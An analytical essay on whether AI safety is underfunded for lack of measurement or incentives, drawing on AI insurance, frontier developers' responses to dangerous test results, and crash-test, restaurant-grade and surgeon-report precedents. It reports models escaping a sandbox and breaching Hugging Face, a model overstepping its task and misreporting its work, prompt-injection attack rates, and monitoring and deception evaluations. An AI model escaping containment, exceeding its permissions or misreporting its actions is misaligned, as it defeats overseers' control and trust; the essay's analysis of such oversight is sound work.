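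Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against some copyright claims. A business that pays OpenAI $100,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a model's mistake could recover at most 1% of its loss. Its own insurer may also refuse to pay because of an AI exclusion. The cap gives the developer less reason to prevent such mistakes, even when everyone can see them.

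### Making developers insure against catastrophes

Trout wants a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining, according to a note with Trout's summary for the Institute for Law & AI.

Trout first considers why a company without insurance might be less careful than society would like, then whether an insurer would increase that care by more than moral hazard reduced it. Trout expects insurance to help little with small, frequent accidents or products that hurt their buyers, since companies that cause these already lose customers. Insurance could help most with rare accidents that cost outsiders more than $100 million, such as a model escaping during testing and committing several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

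Trout had earlier argued that developers take too little care mainly because they could not pay for a catastrophe. The 2025 paper no longer treats this as the main reason, because the largest developers could easily pay $20 billion in damages, about as much as insurers could cover. The paper questions whether some start-ups could pay and says Anthropic might have to raise more money, but Anthropic's cash has since grown to several times that amount.

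The paper puts more weight on the race for market share, in which preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. Psychology matters too, because the developer most willing to build a powerful system quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more experience of rare disasters than AI developers do, and regulators make them prepare for bad years. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving the coming year.

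Insurance could also help pay for safety research that rivals can copy. In the earlier example, no developer would pay for a $50 million method alone. A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could pay for it and share the $150 million saving among its members. It would have a financial reason to do this only if at least $50 million of the saving came from lower insurance claims. Trout does not expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' current products.

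An insurer is more likely to improve safety if it covers a few large developers, which are cheaper to inspect than millions of consumers. If one claim could cost billions, the insurer also has to study the risk in advance rather than wait for claims data. Having only one insurer would help too, because it would keep the benefit of its own research and have no competitors that might charge too little to win customers.

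Trout therefore recommends a law that covers only catastrophes, encourages one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, and stops developers from relying solely on a captive insurer, which they own themselves. Without such a law, the most overconfident developers would probably buy the least insurance.

The members of a compulsory mutual would own the insurer that inspected them, and might prefer lenient inspections if outsiders bore most of the harm. Pricing would also be difficult. Trout finds that insurers can generally price dangers they have identified, but struggle with those nobody has thought of.

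### The nuclear comparison

Trout's main model for such a mutual comes from nuclear power. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American plants already had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of ordinary insurance companies. This insurance did not prevent the accident, though nobody knows how many others it prevented.

Afterwards, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, and a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator must belong to INPO to buy NEIL's insurance, and INPO's inspections now affect the operator's premiums. INPO works mostly through peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the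 federal regulator.

Trout thinks the mutual worked better because its members paid in advance and had a stake in one another's safety. A 1975 law had already made operators share the cost of a very large accident, but only after it happened. Operators did not police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. That accident also brought stricter regulation and public anger, so it is hard to know how much of the later improvement came from insurance. Trout believes the continuing threat of more regulation helped keep the industry's own system working.

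NEIL is also an imperfect comparison for AI because it mainly covers the operators' own losses, such as a damaged plant or lost electricity sales, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. NEIL's record therefore shows that an industry can protect its own property, but it is weaker evidence that insurance would make an industry protect outsiders.

CSIS points out that the nuclear insurance law applies to about a hundred reactors at known sites under one federal regulator. AI models can run in many places at once and change every few months.

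### What cyber insurers learned from ransomware

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from incidents such as data breaches and attacks on a company's computers, is a closer precedent. Like AI risks, cyber risks change quickly, and one flaw can affect thousands of customers. CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature.

For years, cyber insurers made little use of what they knew about customers' security. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined policies and pricing rules that American insurers had filed with regulators. Some insurers charged flat rates, and others mainly considered a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security measures.

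In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore similarly found that insurers rarely made basic security procedures a condition of cover, and that discounts gave customers little reason to improve their security. Insurers did more after an attack, by paying for lawyers and technical experts to deal with it.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, then became much more expensive. By the end of 2021, American cyber insurance cost more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Marsh. Many insurers also lowered their coverage limits and began refusing customers who lacked secure backups or multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

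Even then, insurers often relied on what customers told them. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, Travelers went to court to cancel the company's policy. Travelers alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication in far fewer places than it had stated in its insurance application. The company agreed to the cancellation.

Accounts differ on how much insurers improved security, even within a single work. CSIS argues that insurers' requirements largely shaped corporate cybersecurity, but also that the market never developed the verification that would have let insurers both price risk and push companies to reduce it. Stricter requirements probably led some companies to adopt better security, but those companies were also reading about attacks on their competitors and might have improved anyway.

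Cyber insurers' experience gives some support to both explanations. They priced risk poorly partly because they lacked data. But security specialists had recommended multi-factor authentication and backups for years before most insurers required them. Insurers changed their requirements because they started losing money. While claims were low, an insurer that demanded more than its competitors risked losing customers for little benefit.

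AI insurers may follow the same path for common accidents, as they learn from claims which precautions work. This will be harder if AI changes faster than insurers can learn. Tracey-Lee Kus of Aon told a conference in April 2026 that cyber insurance prices are based on past claims and that underwriting runs on 12-month cycles, Insurance Times reported. An AI model released in March could make a price set in January too low for the rest of the year.

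### Which explanation fits the AI market

The exclusions fit the measurement explanation because they apply to safe and unsafe users alike. Insurers that could tell the two apart would have a reason to keep covering the safe ones. But an insurer may find it cheaper to exclude AI than to investigate a small customer. The low limits on specialist cover are even less informative, since an insurer that feared thousands of simultaneous claims would set low limits even if it could measure each customer's risk perfectly.

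Munich Re's policy for a mortgage-screening tool is better evidence. The tool does one narrow task many times, so an evaluator can compare its output with a clear standard. Munich Re did this and was then willing to insure it. This is only one case, but it suggests that for ordinary business losses, better measurement can be enough to persuade insurers to offer cover. Low demand does not explain the gap well in that part of the market, because many businesses say they want cover.

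The evidence on frontier developers is harder to interpret. Aon reported a shortage of insurance cover, which is not what we would expect if developers bought little insurance because they did not expect to pay for the harm they caused. In that case, insurers should have cover left to sell. But the developers' large known claims have been for matters such as copyright, where claimants can sue and make them pay. Their interest in cover for such claims does not show that they would also insure against a disaster whose victims might never trace it to them.

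For catastrophes, incentives would be a problem even with perfect measurement. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If an insurer offered to cover these losses at an accurate price, a developer that could not pay for the full damage would still have little reason to buy. Measurement would matter if a law required developers to buy this cover, because charging them all the same price would give none of them a reason to become safer.

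Researchers could test this by asking insurers to quote prices for pairs of fictional developers that differed only in their safety evidence, such as the results of an independent attack on their safeguards. Similar quotes would suggest that insurers did not trust the evidence or did not find it worth using. If the safer developer's quote were much lower, and real developers still refused to pay for safety work that cost less than the discount, missing measurement would no longer be a good explanation for underfunding. The researchers would also have to vary how many of the insurer's other customers used the same model, to see how much of the price came from fear of simultaneous losses.

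## When better measurement of AI risk changed spending, and when it did not

Until somebody tries that experiment on insurers, the best evidence is how AI developers responded when they learned something new about the dangers of their own models. Developers rarely publish their safety budgets, so outsiders mostly have to judge the response by delays, extra computing and new safeguards. It is also hard to tell whether the measurement caused a response, because public pressure or competition often changed at about the same time.

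### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when the models escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and code. On 7 August, tests of a different model, Astra, gave such strong results that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability.

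Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026).

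OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, meaning the work models do to produce their output. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as "a fifth of the machine", but the percentage applies only to the monitored work. If that work took a third of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add less than 7% to the total. The 20% figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, which leaves out safety classifiers. According to *OpenAI's safety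 monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead, so the company pays for it, at least at first.

OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down, but its monitoring rules make it possible to partly separate their effects. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had not rated Sol as critical, so the breach probably prompted this part of the spending. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The extension followed directly from a test, although OpenAI was already under pressure over the breach.

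After the breach, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody had been monitoring the models that escaped because the company had underestimated what they could do, Constantin reported. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to this research. This supports the measurement explanation, because managers had misjudged the danger. But a company that expected to pay heavily for a break-in might have monitored the tests anyway.

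Incentives also changed that summer. Every major AI developer had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and the Trump administration was still working out how the government should review new models before release. The company that paused its training was the one with the embarrassing Hugging Face breach. Anthropic could read about the breach too, but it said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. It may have been right about its models, and it had been cautious in other ways. In June it had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

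By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on this test too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

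OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the stronger result. It decided its new safeguards were good enough, and at first limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. In jailbreak tests of one layer of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

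OpenAI's containment problems continued after the August changes. According to OpenAI, it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then ended all live internet access in frontier training. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) linked this change to the series of incidents. OpenAI kept increasing its spending as it learned more, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

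### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal safety evaluations, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

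Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 28 September and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The company therefore seems to have acted on private test results before anyone outside could punish it for them. This is better evidence that measurement matters than the response to the Hugging Face breach, where the knowledge and the bad publicity came at the same time.

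But that summer another OpenAI model had accessed the database of Australia's health system, and the week before the cancellation the company had halted some training with external tools. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released the same model with the same test scores. Customers also dislike an agent that oversteps its task and misreports its work, so the company had a commercial reason to act even if it considered only its own interests.

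OpenAI released Astra with a critical rating for hacking, which mainly threatens outsiders, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra for behaviour that its users would notice. Someone who blames underfunding on missing incentives would find this suspicious, but there is also a safety reason for the difference. OpenAI could restrict what users did with Astra's hacking skills, and Astra respected limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with similar skills that ignored its limits would be harder to contain.

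The cancellation cost OpenAI whatever it would have earned from a model it had already trained. But the delay was short, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter.

### Biology tests and the promise to act on them

In 2023 Anthropic promised to add safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold for biological weapons. In May 2025 it had to decide whether this applied to Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. It added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, and classifiers to block dangerous questions about biology.

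OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It had no definite evidence that the agent would help a novice create a biological threat, but turned on its safeguards for that level of danger as a precaution. In June 2026, as its models approached the top threshold for biology, OpenAI tightened its controls again, and Anthropic took similar steps, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

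These are the clearest cases of a test leading to spending. Because the companies had promised to act, no manager had to show that the safeguards would pay for themselves.

A threshold can give a developer a reason to pay for better measurement. Suppose its policy requires $100 million of safeguards unless it can rule out a danger. A $10 million test with a 30% chance of ruling it out would save the developer an average of $30 million on safeguards, so the test is worth buying even if the developer would bear none of the harm from an attack. This gives the developer no reason to look for dangers that its policy does not mention. The developer may also prefer a lenient test, since its model is more likely to pass.

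A safeguard's cost is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that an early version of their classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer requests. A year later, they reported that a new version added about 1%. An outsider who saw only the falling cost might think Anthropic cared less about biological weapons. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring could fall in the same way.

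Companies set their own thresholds and can change them. About a week before it activated the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic revised its policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It later left its biology filters off the platforms where contractors rate its models, so many conversations went without them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The new version could be stricter, but OpenAI could also loosen its rules.

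### Moving researchers to tools that work

Sometimes a developer learns which safety research works rather than how dangerous a model is. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from trying to fully explain how neural networks work to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

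Fully explaining a model's internal activity had proved difficult, but translating it into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic had begun using tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on models in use, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is what the measurement explanation predicts. Once researchers could see that one line of work produced something useful, they moved towards it without pressure from a new law or lawsuit. But the change shifted effort within safety research, and the announcement does not show that the total budget rose. The 18-month horizon also suggests that the team wanted results soon, which may have mattered as much as the evidence about its methods.

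The shift could make safety worse in the long run. The teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example neglected creative thinking because nobody could measure it, and a complete account of how models work may be neglected for the same reason, even though it might eventually let developers rule out rare dangers. But continuing to fund a method that isn't working leaves less money for other work, which matters more if more capable models are only months away.

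### Low grades and missing scores

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies in its AI Safety Index since December 2024. A panel of outside experts reviews each company's practices, including how it assesses risk, what it discloses and how it plans to keep control of much more capable AI. Anthropic got the best overall grade in the first edition, a C. In each of the two 2025 editions, no company got above a C+ overall or above a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

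Some companies changed course after the first edition, but a deadline they had already agreed to explains the timing better than their grades do. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and xAI promised to publish policies on the risks of their most capable models by the next summit, which took place in February 2025. Meta, which had received an F, published its policy that month, and xAI published a draft a week later. Meta's overall grade rose to a D in July and was still a D in December.

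No developer is known to have increased its safety budget because of its grade. This fits the incentive explanation, since a company that loses no customers over a D has little reason to improve it, but it is only modest evidence against the measurement explanation. The grades mostly describe policies and practices that the companies already knew about, so a safety team learns nothing new from them about whether its model is dangerous. They are also too general for a hospital to learn which model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses.

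The missing scores in Stanford HAI's AI Index are a similar case. The 2024 edition criticized leading developers for testing their models on different responsible AI benchmarks, which made the models hard to compare. The 2025 edition found that standard evaluations were still rare, and the table of scores in the 2026 edition was still mostly empty. After two years of public criticism, the main developers still did not report results on the same tests.

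Publishing a benchmark score costs very little compared with training a model, so expense is a poor excuse for not doing it. But the empty cells in the table are missing disclosures, and a company could double its safety spending without filling any of them.

### Two failures with different victims

If incentives matter more than measurement, developers should work harder on a failure that hurts their customers than on one that hurts outsiders, even when both are easy to observe.

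In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent follows them as though they came from its user. For example, an agent asked to tidy an inbox could send private messages to a stranger. Testers can measure the problem by planting such instructions and counting how often the agent obeys.

In August 2025 Anthropic ran 123 of these attacks against a version of Claude that controls a web browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic then let only 1,000 customers try the product. By November it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against a newer model with better safeguards, though this test used a different set of attacks. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent, and warned in December 2025 that nobody was likely to solve the problem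 completely.

No law required the companies to do this work. They wanted to sell agents that could read email and make purchases, and people will not give their passwords to an agent that a stranger can control. But even with these measurements, the companies did not wait for a solution before releasing agents. Anthropic released its browser agent to a small number of customers when about one in nine test attacks still worked.

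Sexual images made without consent hurt people who may never have used the product. In August 2025, journalists showed that xAI's image generator would produce nude videos of a famous singer in a mode the company advertised as "spicy". xAI kept the mode. At the end of December, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs.

xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers on X on 9 January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. A few days later, xAI said it had stopped Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The best-known measurement came only after these steps. On 22 January the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million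 sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

A lack of measurement cannot have been the main obstacle here. Anyone could see the images. Once governments and the public objected, xAI introduced its restrictions within about two weeks, and it could have done so in August. The spicy mode was also a selling point, so xAI stood to lose customers by making it safer.

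The comparison is imperfect because xAI behaved differently from its competitors. OpenAI and Google already tried to stop their image generators from making sexual pictures of real people, even though the victims there would also have been outsiders. Both sell to businesses and schools that would not want their names connected with such pictures, which may have given them a stronger incentive. The companies' managers may also have disapproved of such pictures. None of these developers has published what it spends on either problem, so the comparison shows how quickly they acted and what prompted them, but not how much they spent.

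### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

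Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Neither explanation predicts this very well. No accident or lawsuit had suddenly made harm more expensive for Anthropic, and competitors could use the six weeks to catch up. Amodei did not point to a new test that showed what the extra work would achieve. Anthropic may have unpublished findings from its own research. It may also want to show other developers and governments that slowing down is possible, or its leaders may have decided that the risk was too high on the evidence they already had.

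The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use the chips for other work until January. If the forecast is right, the announcement is weak evidence that a developer will give up much progress for safety. The delay could still be valuable if the security and alignment teams needed the time before a particular training run, since the forecast doesn't measure what those teams achieve.

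The same caution applies to OpenAI's two-week pause, which covered reinforcement learning on certain models while other research continued. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much the pause delayed Astra's successors.

### Letting outsiders look inside

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

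Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to know things they can't learn from the model alone: how a company uses the model internally, which data its monitors cover and what happens when those monitors raise an alarm.

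| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers | Whether training encourages this, whether it happens in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what its own monitors missed | METR sets its priorities within agreed access |
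| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is spending on measurement itself, and the incentives came first. The pledges followed a summer of break-ins, and OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Six people from Apollo working for four months amounts to two years of one person's work, which would be a very small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

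The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests to see more, and can ask for confidential information to be redacted. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but thought it was a retreat from the original pledge and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

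Both Apollo and Transluce can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. This helps buyers who cannot verify a developer's claims, because a report that discloses its gaps is more informative than one that hides them. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

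A restriction on what Transluce can publish could help show whether AI safety lacks incentives or measurement. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It is not allowed to publish anything about that model, but OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full findings. If OpenAI delays or repairs the model because of those findings, pressure from customers and journalists can't be the reason, since they won't have seen them. If OpenAI fixes only the problems that are made public, it will have known about the others and accepted them.

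## Evidence from cars, restaurants, hospitals and computer security

Nobody will know for some time whether OpenAI acts on findings that the public cannot see. Older industries already offer evidence, because their measurement and incentives sometimes changed at different times. For example, the US government began publishing crash-test results without making carmakers pay more for injuries. British and American banks ran similar cash machines under opposite rules about who paid for fraud.

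### Crash tests and the crashes they leave out

In 1979 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began crashing new cars with dummies inside into a wall at 35 miles an hour and publishing how badly people would have been hurt. No law required carmakers to do well on the test, but the results improved a lot over the next 12 years.

In 1994 Charles Kahane of NHTSA compared the crash-test scores with belted drivers' deaths in real head-on collisions. When a car with a good score hit one with a poor score, the driver of the better car was 20% to 25% less likely to die, after allowing for the cars' weights and the drivers' ages, so the scores reflected real differences in safety. Belted drivers' risk of dying in such collisions also fell by 20% to 25% between the 1979 and 1991 models, and it fell fastest just after the tests began. That decline is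 weaker evidence that publishing the scores made cars safer, because Kahane had no comparison group of carmakers whose cars weren't tested.

A later test shows more clearly that carmakers redesigned their cars. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers had not designed for it, and only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested got one of the top two ratings. By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then got the top rating.

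The institute then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did equally well. Most of the carmakers had protected the driver in the crash that the institute tested, and had done less for the front passenger. The institute started rating the passenger's side as well.

Back seats are a similar case. In American cars built since 2007, a belted passenger in the back is 46% more likely to die in a crash than one in the front, largely because the front has become much safer. In 2022, the institute added a back-seat dummy to one of its older tests, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs got the top rating.

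Crash ratings predict survival in real crashes that resemble the test. In a 2011 study for the institute, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with the best side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst. Real side impacts vary in speed and angle, so the gains extended beyond the exact crash tested in the laboratory.

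All these tests concern people inside the car, who are usually the buyer and the buyer's family. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, has also rated how badly cars injure pedestrians since 1997. For years it published that rating next to the one for occupants, so buyers could see both. Carmakers did much better on the rating for occupants. A car first earned the maximum for adult occupants in 2001, but none earned it for pedestrians until 2005, the year EU law began to require pedestrian protection in new designs. In 2009 Euro NCAP merged the ratings to make it harder for carmakers to get five stars for a car that was dangerous to pedestrians.

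The same laboratory measured harm to people inside the car and to people outside it, but carmakers were slower to reduce harm to those outside, as the incentive explanation predicts. Engineering may explain part of the delay, because a bonnet that cushions a pedestrian's head needs empty space above the engine.

Air pollution also harms outsiders. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University tested two of the cars on the road with portable instruments in 2013 and found that they emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Owners had no reason to complain, because the cars drove well and other people breathed the fumes. The company admitted the deception in 2015, after regulators followed up on the road tests.

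### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection: A for 90 or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but restaurants had not displayed the results in their windows.

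*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied inspections and tax records from 1996 to 1998 for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterward, restaurants with an A earned 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose by about 0.7% for those with a B and fell by about 1% for those with a C.

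Scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display the card. They rose by 3.25 points in cities where display was voluntary, although owners there may have expected it to become compulsory. This part of the study had no comparison group without cards, because from January 1998 inspectors issued one to every restaurant they visited. Jin and Leslie therefore mainly compared scores before and after, adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. One such change, in July 1997, removed the inspector's overall impression from the score. It raised scores by about eight points, nearly twice as much as mandatory display did, presumably without improving hygiene.

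Inspectors might also have become more generous once a B could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that usually come from food. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and these illnesses with other digestive disorders. Food-related admissions fell by about 20%, which suggested that kitchens really had become cleaner.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared. Officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

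Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions in a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but found that admissions varied too much for them to detect even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They also collected the reports of food-borne illness that doctors and laboratories must file by law.

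The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg farm. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across Southern California, including in places that had not changed how they graded restaurants. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

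Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying the original method to places where the policy had not changed. A sound method should show no effect there.

| Area tested, 1995–1999 | Grading changed in 1998? | Apparent fall in food-related hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Yes | 24% to 27% |
| Rest of Southern California | No | 24% to 27% |

The original method also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues removed this assumption, they no longer found an effect from the cards.

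In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and Northern California but not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have affected nearby counties, for example if a restaurant chain cleaned up all its kitchens in the region. But to explain this pattern, the effect on nearby counties would have to be about as strong as the effect in Los Angeles itself, and the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

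The new analysis does not prove that the cards failed to protect anyone. According to Ho and colleagues, a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so better methods could miss even a large benefit. Los Angeles had about 213 salmonella admissions a year. If people fell ill independently, that number would typically vary by about 15 from year to year. A 20% fall, or 43 admissions, would then stand out. If people were instead admitted in groups of 20 who had eaten the same food, the number would typically vary by about 65, which would hide the fall.

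Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for scores and revenue, so those still stand. Diners responded to the cards, and restaurants had a reason to improve their grades, but it is less clear how much safer the food became.

Restaurant grades also depend on the inspector. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in restaurant grading. In New York, inspectors scored so differently that a restaurant's grade was unreliable.

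Where and how prominently information appears also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced these intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

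### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things about their condition that the data leave out.

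This gives surgeons a way to improve their figures without operating any better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away the sick patients and takes 20 more healthy ones, the rate falls to 2%. But if 20% of the sick patients die without surgery, four of them die instead of two. Adjusting for illness removes this advantage only if the database records everything that makes these patients sicker.

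*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by following everyone who might have needed surgery. It used records of nearly 1.8 million heart attacks among Americans aged 65 and over from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals can do little to choose these patients. The study compared changes in their treatment and health in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in all other states, and separately with changes in three nearby states.

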